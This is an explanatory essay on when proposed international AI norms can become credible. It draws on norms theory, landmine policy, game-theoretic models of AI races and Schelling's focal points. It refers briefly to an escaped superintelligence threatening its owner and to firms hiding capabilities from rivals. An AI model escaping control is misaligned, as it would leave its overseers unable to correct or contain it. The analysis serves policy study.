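# How to Judge Whether a Proposed AI Norm Can Become Credible, and What Makes International Norms Last

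## What an international norm is, and when it is credible

An international norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for states or other actors in world politics. One such norm is that armies do not attack medics. No world police force enforces these rules, so much depends on whether others disapprove when someone breaks them. Scholars have studied norms closely for about thirty-five years, and Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener (2026), in *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, describe the subject as a sub-discipline of international relations. Governments, companies and campaigners are now proposing norms for artificial intelligence. The practical question about each proposal is whether powerful actors could come to expect it of one another.

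Signatures alone don't settle whether a norm is credible. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with the heads of ten AI companies and four civil society groups. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, lists all the signers. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*), but the signers set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, says the call lacks teeth. Nobody can yet say what would happen to a signer who ignored it.

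The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but it has still answered publicly for its landmine policy. The Clinton and Biden administrations, a quarter of a century apart, both explained why they were keeping some of their mines.

### The parts of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), gives the usual definition of a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a ...". The word "appropriate" matters because a norm is about what one ought to do, which takes a community to judge, while many rules are about what works. Some norms hold only in a single region, and some command far more agreement than others.

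Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks this definition into parts that one can check. A norm has a particular actor, a particular action, and a sense that the actor ought to take that action. Her example is that good governments ought to regulate elections so that they are free and fair. A community has to share all three parts, and they have to be specific enough for someone to identify a violator, because, she argues, something that nobody could violate isn't a norm.

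Neither definition explains why anyone complies. The most useful account of that is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's, in *Norms in the Wild* (2017). She starts from preferences, meaning what a person would choose all things considered, not what the person likes. A mother may dislike hitting her son but do it anyway, because the other parents around her hit their children and she fears they would look down on her if she didn't. Her choice depends on an *empirical expectation*, which is a belief about what others will do, and a *normative expectation*, which is a belief about what others think one ought to do. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of their "reference network" follows it and thinks they ought to follow it too. The reference network is the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the decision.

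The conditions matter because they separate a norm from private conviction. In her earlier book, *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri imagines a culture where many people sincerely condemn corruption and the law forbids bribery, yet bribery is everywhere. You could not predict whether a person there would pay a bribe from knowing that they disapprove of bribery. The reference network matters just as much. Bicchieri notes that residents of Brazil's favelas punish people who steal from the group but not those who steal from outsiders.

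She developed these ideas for people, so applying them to states is a simplification. It treats the expectations of the officials who make a decision as the state's own, and those officials may be worried about how allies, voters and generals will all react. But it at least focuses on what matters, the beliefs decision-makers hold about each other.

### Habits, conventions, moral principles and laws

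Some regular behaviour is just habit and involves no obligation. In Jurkovich's example, American adults drink coffee in the morning, and nobody shames the ones who don't.

A convention is closer to a norm, since people follow it because others do. Sweden switched smoothly from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, presumably because, as Bicchieri explains, nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right. Empirical expectations are more or less enough to sustain a convention. Following a social norm often means giving something up, so people are tempted to leave compliance to others. AI companies could probably settle on a common format for reporting accidents as a convention, but a limit on what they may build would probably be harder to sustain, because each company would be tempted to let the others comply without doing so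 itself.

Jurkovich and Bicchieri distinguish norms from moral principles in different ways. For Jurkovich, a moral principle that falls short of a norm does not specify who must act. Everyone in a society may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but the result may be only shared sadness, because no one in particular has failed to do anything. Bicchieri looks at motive instead. A person who holds a rule as a moral one follows it whatever others do or think, so fairness may be a social norm for one person and a moral rule for another. The two views are compatible, but Jurkovich's is easier to apply to a written proposal. In the opening of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Dutch government (Government.nl, 2026), the signers accept a "collective responsibility" to protect citizens, businesses and institutions, which is a principle. The companies'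 promise to have shutdown mechanisms specifies an actor and an action, so it at least has the form of a norm.

Jurkovich adds a category for good deeds that nobody is obliged to do. If people praise an act but don't object when others fail to do it, it is not yet a norm. In April 2017, for example, the United Nations announced that forty-one donors, mostly states, had pledged six billion dollars for humanitarian aid in Syria. Other governments could praise the pledges as the right thing to do. Donors frequently fail to pay what they pledge, however, and she doubts that other governments would have punished them for it.

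A law can also exist without a matching norm. American law forbids streaming films without paying for them, but in Jurkovich's college dormitory nobody lost standing for doing so. Her more serious example is torture. The United States has ratified the UN convention against it, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll 63 per cent of American respondents said torture was often or sometimes justified, and only 15 per cent said it never was. The poll measures what Americans themselves approve of, which on Bicchieri's account isn't quite the same as what they expect of each other, but it still makes it hard to assume that a norm accompanied the treaty.

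### How to detect a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink warn against inferring a norm from behaviour, such as assuming there is a norm against something because states don't do it. Researchers who define a norm by what states do can't then find out whether the norm changes what states do. Bicchieri points out a second problem, with prohibitions in particular. When people obey a prohibition, an observer sees only that they don't do the forbidden thing, and they could have many other reasons for not doing it.

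Another way to identify a norm is to examine what actors say when they depart from it. Because a norm involves a shared sense of what one ought to do, these actors tend to explain themselves, which leaves a record. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the American position on landmines in Korea. They argue that without a norm, the United States would have had no need to mention those mines, let alone justify them.

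On 17 September 1997, in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton announced that he could not sign the landmine treaty that negotiators had just drafted in Oslo. He called landmines "hidden killers" and said he wanted all anti-personnel mines gone, but he argued that Korea was different. There, he said, 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul, and the mines lay in marked fields where no civilians lived. He had asked for time to phase these mines out and for permission to keep certain anti-tank mines, but got neither. When a reporter asked whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, he replied, "We're not in their company", and began listing the mines his government had destroyed.

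A fact sheet released the same day, the White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), called the security situation there "unique" and set a target of 2006 for having alternatives ready. The United States missed that target. In 2022 the Biden administration accepted the key requirements of the Ottawa Convention everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, where it kept the option of using mines. The White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022) again cites "unique circumstances" as the reason. Anyone judging by behaviour in Korea alone would have concluded that there was no norm.

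Finnemore and Sikkink's inference is a little hasty, though. Clinton had himself called for the global elimination of landmines in 1994, so he was partly explaining a departure from his own promise. He also had to consider soldiers' families and Congress. Jurkovich objects more generally that people also give moral reasons for optional good deeds, so justification is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a norm. In her view, the decisive evidence is how others react to a breach.

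Clinton's speech contains both boasts and excuses. He took credit for the $153 million that the United States had spent on clearing mines since 1993, but a government that had spent less would hardly have needed an excuse. He also made excuses about Korea. Excuses are better evidence of a norm than boasts, because people mostly make them when they expect blame, and the reporter's question suggests that Clinton was right to expect it. Even an insincere excuse shows what the speaker thinks the audience believes.

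The latest change in American policy is harder to interpret. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that lifted the geographic limits on using mines and called them a "force multiplier". He was arguing that mines are useful, whereas his predecessors had argued that one place was exceptional. The memo came to light through a Washington Post story, carried by the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, rather than as a public explanation. Hegseth still showed some deference to the norm by keeping a requirement that remotely delivered mines be able to destroy and deactivate themselves, and by promising steps to limit harm to civilians.

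The norm was still visible by Jurkovich's test. Amnesty International said the reversal would erode the prohibition, and former senator Patrick Leahy, who took part in the 1997 treaty negotiation, said the reversal invited other nations to do the same. But Amnesty is a campaign group and Leahy has long opposed the weapon, so objections from allied governments would be stronger evidence of a norm among states.

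### When a norm is credible

A *credible norm* is one that the relevant actors expect most others to follow and expect to be blamed or punished for breaking. The first part is an empirical expectation. The second combines a normative expectation with the belief that others will act on their disapproval. Bicchieri's definition does not require that belief. She allows for reactions from slight displeasure to extreme punishment, and for norms that nobody enforces. The stronger condition seems right for rival states and companies, because a government with a great deal to gain from a breach is unlikely to worry about disapproval that nobody voices. Whether even loud disapproval would restrain it is a separate and harder question.

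The two halves can exist separately. In the corrupt culture that Bicchieri imagines, people could know that their neighbours condemn bribery and still expect them all to pay bribes. The Paris Call is at some risk of the same problem, because a signature is decent evidence of what the signer is willing to say everyone ought to do, but much weaker evidence of what the signer will do when a competitor is ahead.

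A norm's credibility does not depend on its merit. Bicchieri cites an estimate that 100 million girls would marry before the age of eighteen within a decade. In parts of Tamil Nadu, in southern India, girls who marry after puberty face a strong stigma. Parents who would rather keep a daughter in school may marry her off because they know what other families do and what those families would say. That norm is highly credible. The norms that upheld slavery were once credible too, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that many people who owned no slaves thought slavery perfectly appropriate. They add that people who promote a norm do not see it as bad.

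Just as often, a practice that would benefit everyone fails to take hold. Where a village has no latrines, everyone would be healthier if everyone built and used them, but a family that switches alone does the extra work and still lives with polluted water. Bicchieri argues that the new practice lasts only if villagers expect each other to keep to it and believe that most of them think they should. The health benefits don't create those expectations by themselves. Someone who shows that a proposed AI norm would make the world safer therefore still has to show that it could last.

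Norms take time to form, and Finnemore and Sikkink divide the process into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for a new standard) try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. Many norms never reach this tipping point. If one does, a cascade begins, in which other states adopt the norm because they feel pressure to conform, they want legitimacy and their leaders want to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most have with women's right to vote. Observers will hear many excuses for violations while a norm is spreading, but they may hear as little about a norm that everyone takes for granted as about one that doesn't exist.

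### The actors and the basic terms in AI

Finnemore and Sikkink were writing about norms for states, but AI norms also involve companies and researchers. States can pass laws and control exports, but a few companies build the most capable systems, and their researchers know things that outsiders don't and can refuse to do certain work. The signers of the Paris text say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Each group has its own reference network. A laboratory's leaders may care more about what two rival laboratories are doing than about what sixty governments think, so a norm that is credible among governments may not be credible among laboratories.

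Three terms recur in the proposals. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves, so a rule for frontier developers may cover different companies from one year to the next. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is a poor trigger for a rule because it describes effects rather than a particular system, and by the time everyone agrees that the effects have arrived, it may be late to start agreeing on conduct. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People already use AI to help with such research, so a norm against recursive self-improvement would need an agreed line between the two.

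## Whether actors would comply, and punish, if others did

A norm's credibility depends on what actors expect of each other, but expecting others to comply can give an actor a reason to comply or a reason to cheat. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, distinguishes these cases by comparing what each actor gets from each combination of choices.

### Three games

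Consider two rival states that have each promised to hold back from some activity. Each can keep or break its promise, without knowing what the other will do. The letters in this table stand for how much a state values each outcome, all things considered.

| | The other restrains itself | The other breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R | S |
| **Break** | T | P |

R is the reward each state gets when both show restraint, and T is the temptation payoff a state gets when only it breaks the norm. P is what each gets when both break it, and S is what a state gets when only it shows restraint. The ranking of these four payoffs determines what kind of problem the norm has to solve. The numbers below are only illustrations.

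| Game | R | T | P | S | Best choice if the other restrains itself | Best choice if the other breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Restrain | Break |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Restrain | Break |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Break | Break |

Conventions, such as the common format for accident reports, are cases of pure coordination, where "restraint" just means using the format. Nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it, so nobody has to enforce it. But a poor convention can be just as stable as a good one. Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, points out that an established norm is hard to overturn when complying is in everyone's interest, and that the norm that wins need not be the best.

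In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares goes hungry. A norm with this structure sustains itself once the actors trust each other, because an actor does worse by breaking it alone than by keeping it with the others. Mutual breach is also stable, since no actor gains by complying alone.

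In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Trust isn't enough to sustain a norm in this situation, because a state in this position gets a payoff of 5 by breaking the norm and only 3 by keeping it, even when it is certain its rival will comply. Something else has to make breaking the norm unattractive.

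### How much confidence a stag hunt requires

Suppose a state puts the probability that its rival will restrain itself at p. Its own restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and a breach is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the gain from restraint if the rival complies, weighted by the chance that it does. The right side is the loss if it doesn't, weighted in the same way. In a stag hunt both differences are positive, so solving for p gives the lowest confidence at which restraint is worthwhile:

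p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, p* is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. Both states do best if both comply, but a state that thought its rival only 60 per cent likely to comply would break the norm, because its expected payoff would be 2.6 from breaking it and 2.4 from complying.

The probability p quantifies what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The formula also implies that protection, as well as reassurance, can help a norm start. If some form of protection raised S from 0 to 1, making it less disastrous to be the only state showing restraint, the threshold would fall from two thirds to a half. Adding participants makes a norm harder to start. Suppose a state with a threshold of two thirds has five rivals that decide independently, and the norm is useful only if all five keep to it. The state then has to be about 92 per cent sure of each one.

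In the prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the inequality. Blame can change this by lowering T. If a state that broke the norm while the other complied received blame that it counted as a loss of 3, T would fall from 5 to 2, and the game would become a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. Blame that counted as a loss of only 1 would leave T at 4, still above R, so the inequality would still fail. A credible norm therefore needs a normative expectation as well as an empirical one when the temptation is large, and the disapproval has to harm the violator.

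### Repetition, and the delay before anyone notices

Rivals usually deal with each other more than once, which gives them another way to punish a breach. Suppose each side restrains itself until it notices a breach, then breaks the norm forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an actor gives to the next round relative to the current one. Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − δ).

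Now suppose that a breach goes unnoticed for k rounds. The violator collects T in each of those rounds and P in every round afterwards, which is worth

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP. Collecting the terms in δᵏ gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If δ is 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15, and the value of a breach depends on how long it stays hidden.

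| Rounds before the rival notices | δᵏ | Value of the breach | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16.8 | No |

If each round lasts three months, the norm between these two rivals can survive when violations stay hidden for nine months, but not for a year. The rivals' values and patience are the same in the third and fourth rows, so faster detection can rescue a norm even between actors who don't like or trust each other, provided that monitoring (the subject of a later section) can deliver it.

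This result shows only that restraint is possible. Breaking the norm in every round is also stable, since neither side gains by being the only one to stop. A grim trigger is also dangerous in practice because one false alarm ends cooperation for good. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that cooperation doesn't always require perfect observation, but the actors must be patient enough and must detect and punish breaches well enough.

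The relationship must also have no known last round. If both sides know that the tenth round is the last, neither can be punished later for breaking the norm in that round, so both break it. Since both will break it in the tenth round anyway, neither has a reason to keep it in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives the standard result that mutual defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. An uncertain ending does less damage, but it still lowers δ, because a round that may never come counts for less. With the numbers above, restraint fails once each round has more than a 50% chance of being the last, even if the rival notices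 a breach after a single round.

### When one breach could win the race

The argument from repetition assumes that a violator still has something to lose when its rival finds out. That is reasonable for tariffs or fishing quotas, but in a race the violator may by then have a lead that nobody can reverse. Suppose this happens with probability q, in which case the violator keeps collecting T forever. Otherwise the rival retaliates as before. The violator's average payoff after discovery then rises from P to qT + (1 − q)P, which replaces P in the condition for restraint.

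With the same numbers, if a violation is discovered after one round, restraint fails once q exceeds 37.5 per cent. If discovery takes three rounds, restraint fails once q exceeds about 2 per cent. When q reaches 50 per cent, no amount of patience can sustain restraint, because the violator's expected future is already as good as mutual restraint. Above 50 per cent, more patience makes restraint harder to sustain, because an actor who cares more about the future also cares more about a permanent victory.

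Abraham and colleagues build this problem into a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. In each round two countries choose either baseline development or a faster and riskier kind. AGI may arrive in any round, and when it does the game ends. Until then both countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country has to pick one policy and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

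((1 − n) / n) × (G − c) < C − F.

Here n is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, G is the expected gain from accelerating alone, and c is the cost to both countries of a risky AGI. C is the interim return from mutual restraint, and F is the interim return from accelerating alone. If G exceeds c by 3 and C exceeds F by 1, restraint holds only while the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below one quarter. Abraham and colleagues keep that chance constant, but comparing different values suggests that restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

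Accelerating alone may well earn more in the meantime, making F larger than C. If G also exceeds c, the inequality fails at every value of n, and only the threat of retaliation could support restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that, with a grim trigger, stable cooperation is possible when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

Compliance depends on whether a rival can respond before a secret advance becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers, which lasts only as long as each would have enough time to respond if the other cheated in secret. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses make the pause last longer. It ends sooner when the two countries are more alike, so equality between rivals makes an agreement more fragile, even though it might seem to make the agreement fairer.

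### Who would do the punishing

When one of two rivals breaks a norm, the other can retaliate simply by no longer complying. This works badly in a larger group. If a dozen states observe a limit and one breaks it, a state that abandons the limit in response also hurts the ten others that did nothing wrong. Punishing the violator alone would be better, but punishment usually hurts the punisher too, so each state would prefer to leave it to another.

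Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt his models and described them in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). In the "norms game", twenty agents get repeated opportunities to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other nineteen agents loses 1. Every agent that sees the defection can punish the defector, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

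Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each set to one of eight values between 0 and 1. Whenever an agent has an opportunity to defect, the computer draws a random probability that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness exceeds that probability. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. After four rounds, the most successful agents leave two offspring each and the least successful leave none. Small random mutations continue to introduce new strategies.

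Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations and got three very different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with far more runs. Punishing defectors lowers a vengeful agent's own score but benefits everyone, so vengeful agents tend to do worse than agents who leave defections unpunished. As vengefulness disappears, bold agents do better.

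Axelrod's proposed remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In the second game, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it risks a penalty of 9 from any agent that notices, and imposing the penalty lowers the punisher's own payoff by 2. A single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. The norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod argued that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

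That conclusion did not hold in longer runs. Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but over the long run it usually collapsed. This happens because, once nearly everyone complies, the few remaining defections are those that agents are very unlikely to see, so an agent that ignores one is unlikely to get caught either. Willingness to punish then fades, and when bolder agents appear, too few punishers are left to stop them.

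The results also depended on choices Axelrod made more or less arbitrarily. In a single round, an agent could gain at most 3 by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo divided the losses from metapunishment, for both punisher and punished, by ten. They thought this was more realistic because people grumble at a latecomer but seldom at colleagues who didn't complain about the latecomer. The norm then collapsed quickly. A lower mutation rate also sped up the collapse, as did some equally reasonable rules for choosing which agents reproduce.

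But when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. The larger gain led to enough visible defections to keep agents punishing, and to expose those who didn't. The researchers doubt that the norm would last if agents could punish defectors without also punishing bystanders who fail to punish, or the reverse.

Twenty simple agents that copy successful strategies are very different from governments, so none of these figures carries over to world politics, but the mechanism seems more useful. A proposal that relies on states to sanction a violator has to explain why they would do so despite the harm to themselves. Saying that others would press them to do it leaves unexplained why those others would apply the pressure. The simulations also give a reason to distrust a long period without violations. Perfect compliance may mean that a norm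 is strong, or that nobody has recently had to show that they would enforce it.

### Which game AI development resembles

Different AI norms pose different problems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs standard-setting with coordination games, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and capability races with the prisoner's dilemma. The last pairing is disputed. International relations scholars had a similar argument about arms long before AI. Dasdan notes that in 1978 Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself threatens the others, as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

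The popular argument for treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that if we don't build AI, our rivals will, and that would be worse. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this argument and disputes it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a formal version, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a coefficient of rivalry. A state that pauses alone to work on safety loses security whenever its rival carries on. This result is hard to avoid if one accepts the formula, but the formula has no term for catastrophe. The justification for this omission is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. Some governments may think this way, but the justification becomes less persuasive as the danger from misaligned AI gets closer.

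Dasdan makes a more careful case. For identical actors in a single round, the tragedy follows if and only if each does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all would be better off if everyone showed restraint. A computer has checked the proofs, so the doubt is about whether AI development meets these conditions. Dasdan claims only that AI development has this structure if it does. The case gets stronger as the number of actors grows, because if the private gain from defecting and the total harm are both fixed, each actor bears a smaller share of the harm it causes.

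*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-developed case for the stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main assumption behind racing, that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that racing would then be disastrous. A rival facing permanent subjection would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people who ran it enormous power over their own country. On this view T is low because the winner would gain little.

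Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order their argument requires, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The threshold is then 1 / (8 + 1), so a state should restrain itself if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This supports their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But in another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It regards both outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. On those figures, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint before holding back. Although both examples are stag hunts, the second would require much stronger verification than the first.

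The one-round model from Abraham and colleagues shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still has a chance x of arriving first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay the shared cost c. The expected gain from accelerating alone is G = (0.5 − x)(A − B). When G exceeds c the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and when c exceeds G it is a coordination game of the stag-hunt kind. Putting their payoffs into the formula for p* gives a very simple result:

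p* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

The confidence a country needs is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the loss from catastrophe. If A is 10, B is 5 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1. A shared loss of 4 then makes restraint worthwhile at 25 per cent confidence, and a loss of 2 at 50 per cent, but with a loss of 0.5 no level of confidence is enough. People who call AI a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a stag hunt could therefore disagree only about the size of this fraction. The model assumes that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, so a country has no safety reason to hold back once a rival has started. If a second racer added to the danger, restraint would be easier.

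*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in strength and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In its model, each of two states chooses to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and the cost of catastrophe is measured on the same scale. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if that cost is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

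Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the first threshold to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has roughly the same effect. Unequal states can face a worse outcome, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the algebra doesn't depend on their affiliation. The more serious limits are that the model lets the states choose only once and assumes they both know, and agree on, how much harm a catastrophe would cause.

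Both readings assume that the rivals would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which may be wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs for each round of T = 2.4, P = 2 (both unsafe), R = 1 (both safe) and S = 0.6. Game theorists call this game Deadlock, because both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The dilemma appears only because unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is therefore the better joint policy only if the risk exceeds about 13 per cent. Governments that put the risk below the equivalent threshold for their own race would have no reason to want a norm of restraint.

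Compliance also depends on who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model, developers who skip safety procedures move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves, which partly deters them. In the influential model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which pushes their competitors to do the same. When the harm falls on everyone, a racer considers only its own share.

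Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much this matters among three laboratories. In the model, they race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch that period to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. More usefully for norms, Gan finds that when one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each company with as much to gain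 from speed as before.

The most hopeful of the recent models, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms that can react to each other by changing their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low levels of risk, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a form of pacing is, in which a firm that is ahead can stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. At levels in between, both equilibria are possible. The firms care only about profit, so their restraint doesn't depend on concern for the public.

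However, the model has no finish line, so it leaves out the case in which one breach wins outright and a firm that falls behind can no longer respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, because a violator that stays hidden longer can build a larger lead. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

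In these models, the perceived danger matters more than the game's label, and the actors have to share that perception. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing surveys of researchers, American opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. That is fair evidence of what researchers and the American public believe, but much weaker evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, or what they think the other believes. In the example where accelerating alone gains 1, a government that puts the loss from catastrophe at 4 would need only 25 per cent confidence that its rival would hold back in order to do the same. But if it knows that the rival puts the loss at 0.5, it should expect the rival to race, so it would race too.

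## Whether the rule is clear enough to follow and to judge

Those models all assume that each side can tell restraint from a breach. Real rules are often open to dispute, and disputes take time to settle. In the repeated game, restraint failed once a breach stayed hidden for four rounds. If a rival needs two rounds to notice a suspicious project and two more to establish that the rule covers it, the violator gains as much as if it had kept the project secret for four rounds. Vague wording can also lead one side to retaliate when the other has only done what it honestly believed the rule allowed.

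The international lawyer Thomas Franck called a rule's clarity "determinacy" in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990). He argued that a clear rule is harder to disobey because violators have fewer ways to justify themselves. He also saw that a very simple rule can produce absurd results in cases its drafters didn't foresee. A rule with careful exceptions avoids those results, but someone all sides trust has to apply it, and rival AI powers currently have no one like that.

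### Conspicuous lines

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some limits hold even between enemies who cannot negotiate. He began by asking people to name heads or tails and told them they would win only if a partner they couldn't talk to named the same side. Of those he asked, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. He asked others where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had agreed on neither. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. None of these answers is better on its merits than the alternatives. People pick an answer like this, now called a focal point, because it stands out and they expect the other person to notice that too.

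Schelling thought that limits in war work in the same way. Armies on both sides in the Second World War had poison gas and, in Europe, kept it off the battlefield without any wartime agreement. They might both have preferred some other rule, such as allowing gas against soldiers but not civilians. But then they would have had to settle how much gas to allow, where and in what circumstances, which enemies can't do by guessing. A ban on all gas avoids those questions and makes violations easier to recognize. A single gas shell plainly breaks it, whereas under a limit of a thousand shells, the thousand-and-first looks much like the one before it, and the other side has to wonder whether a response is worth the trouble.

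Nuclear weapons show that the line a rule draws need not closely match the harm. The smallest nuclear weapons do less damage than a large conventional raid, yet Schelling argued that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons matters because everyone recognises it. That distinction is a difference in kind, unlike a numerical threshold, which marks a difference in degree.

Numerical limits can work too, but they usually need an explicit agreement and a method of counting. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, a figure they would not have reached without negotiating. The treaty also counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. That rule was a crude measure of destructive power, but both sides could apply it and get the same answer.

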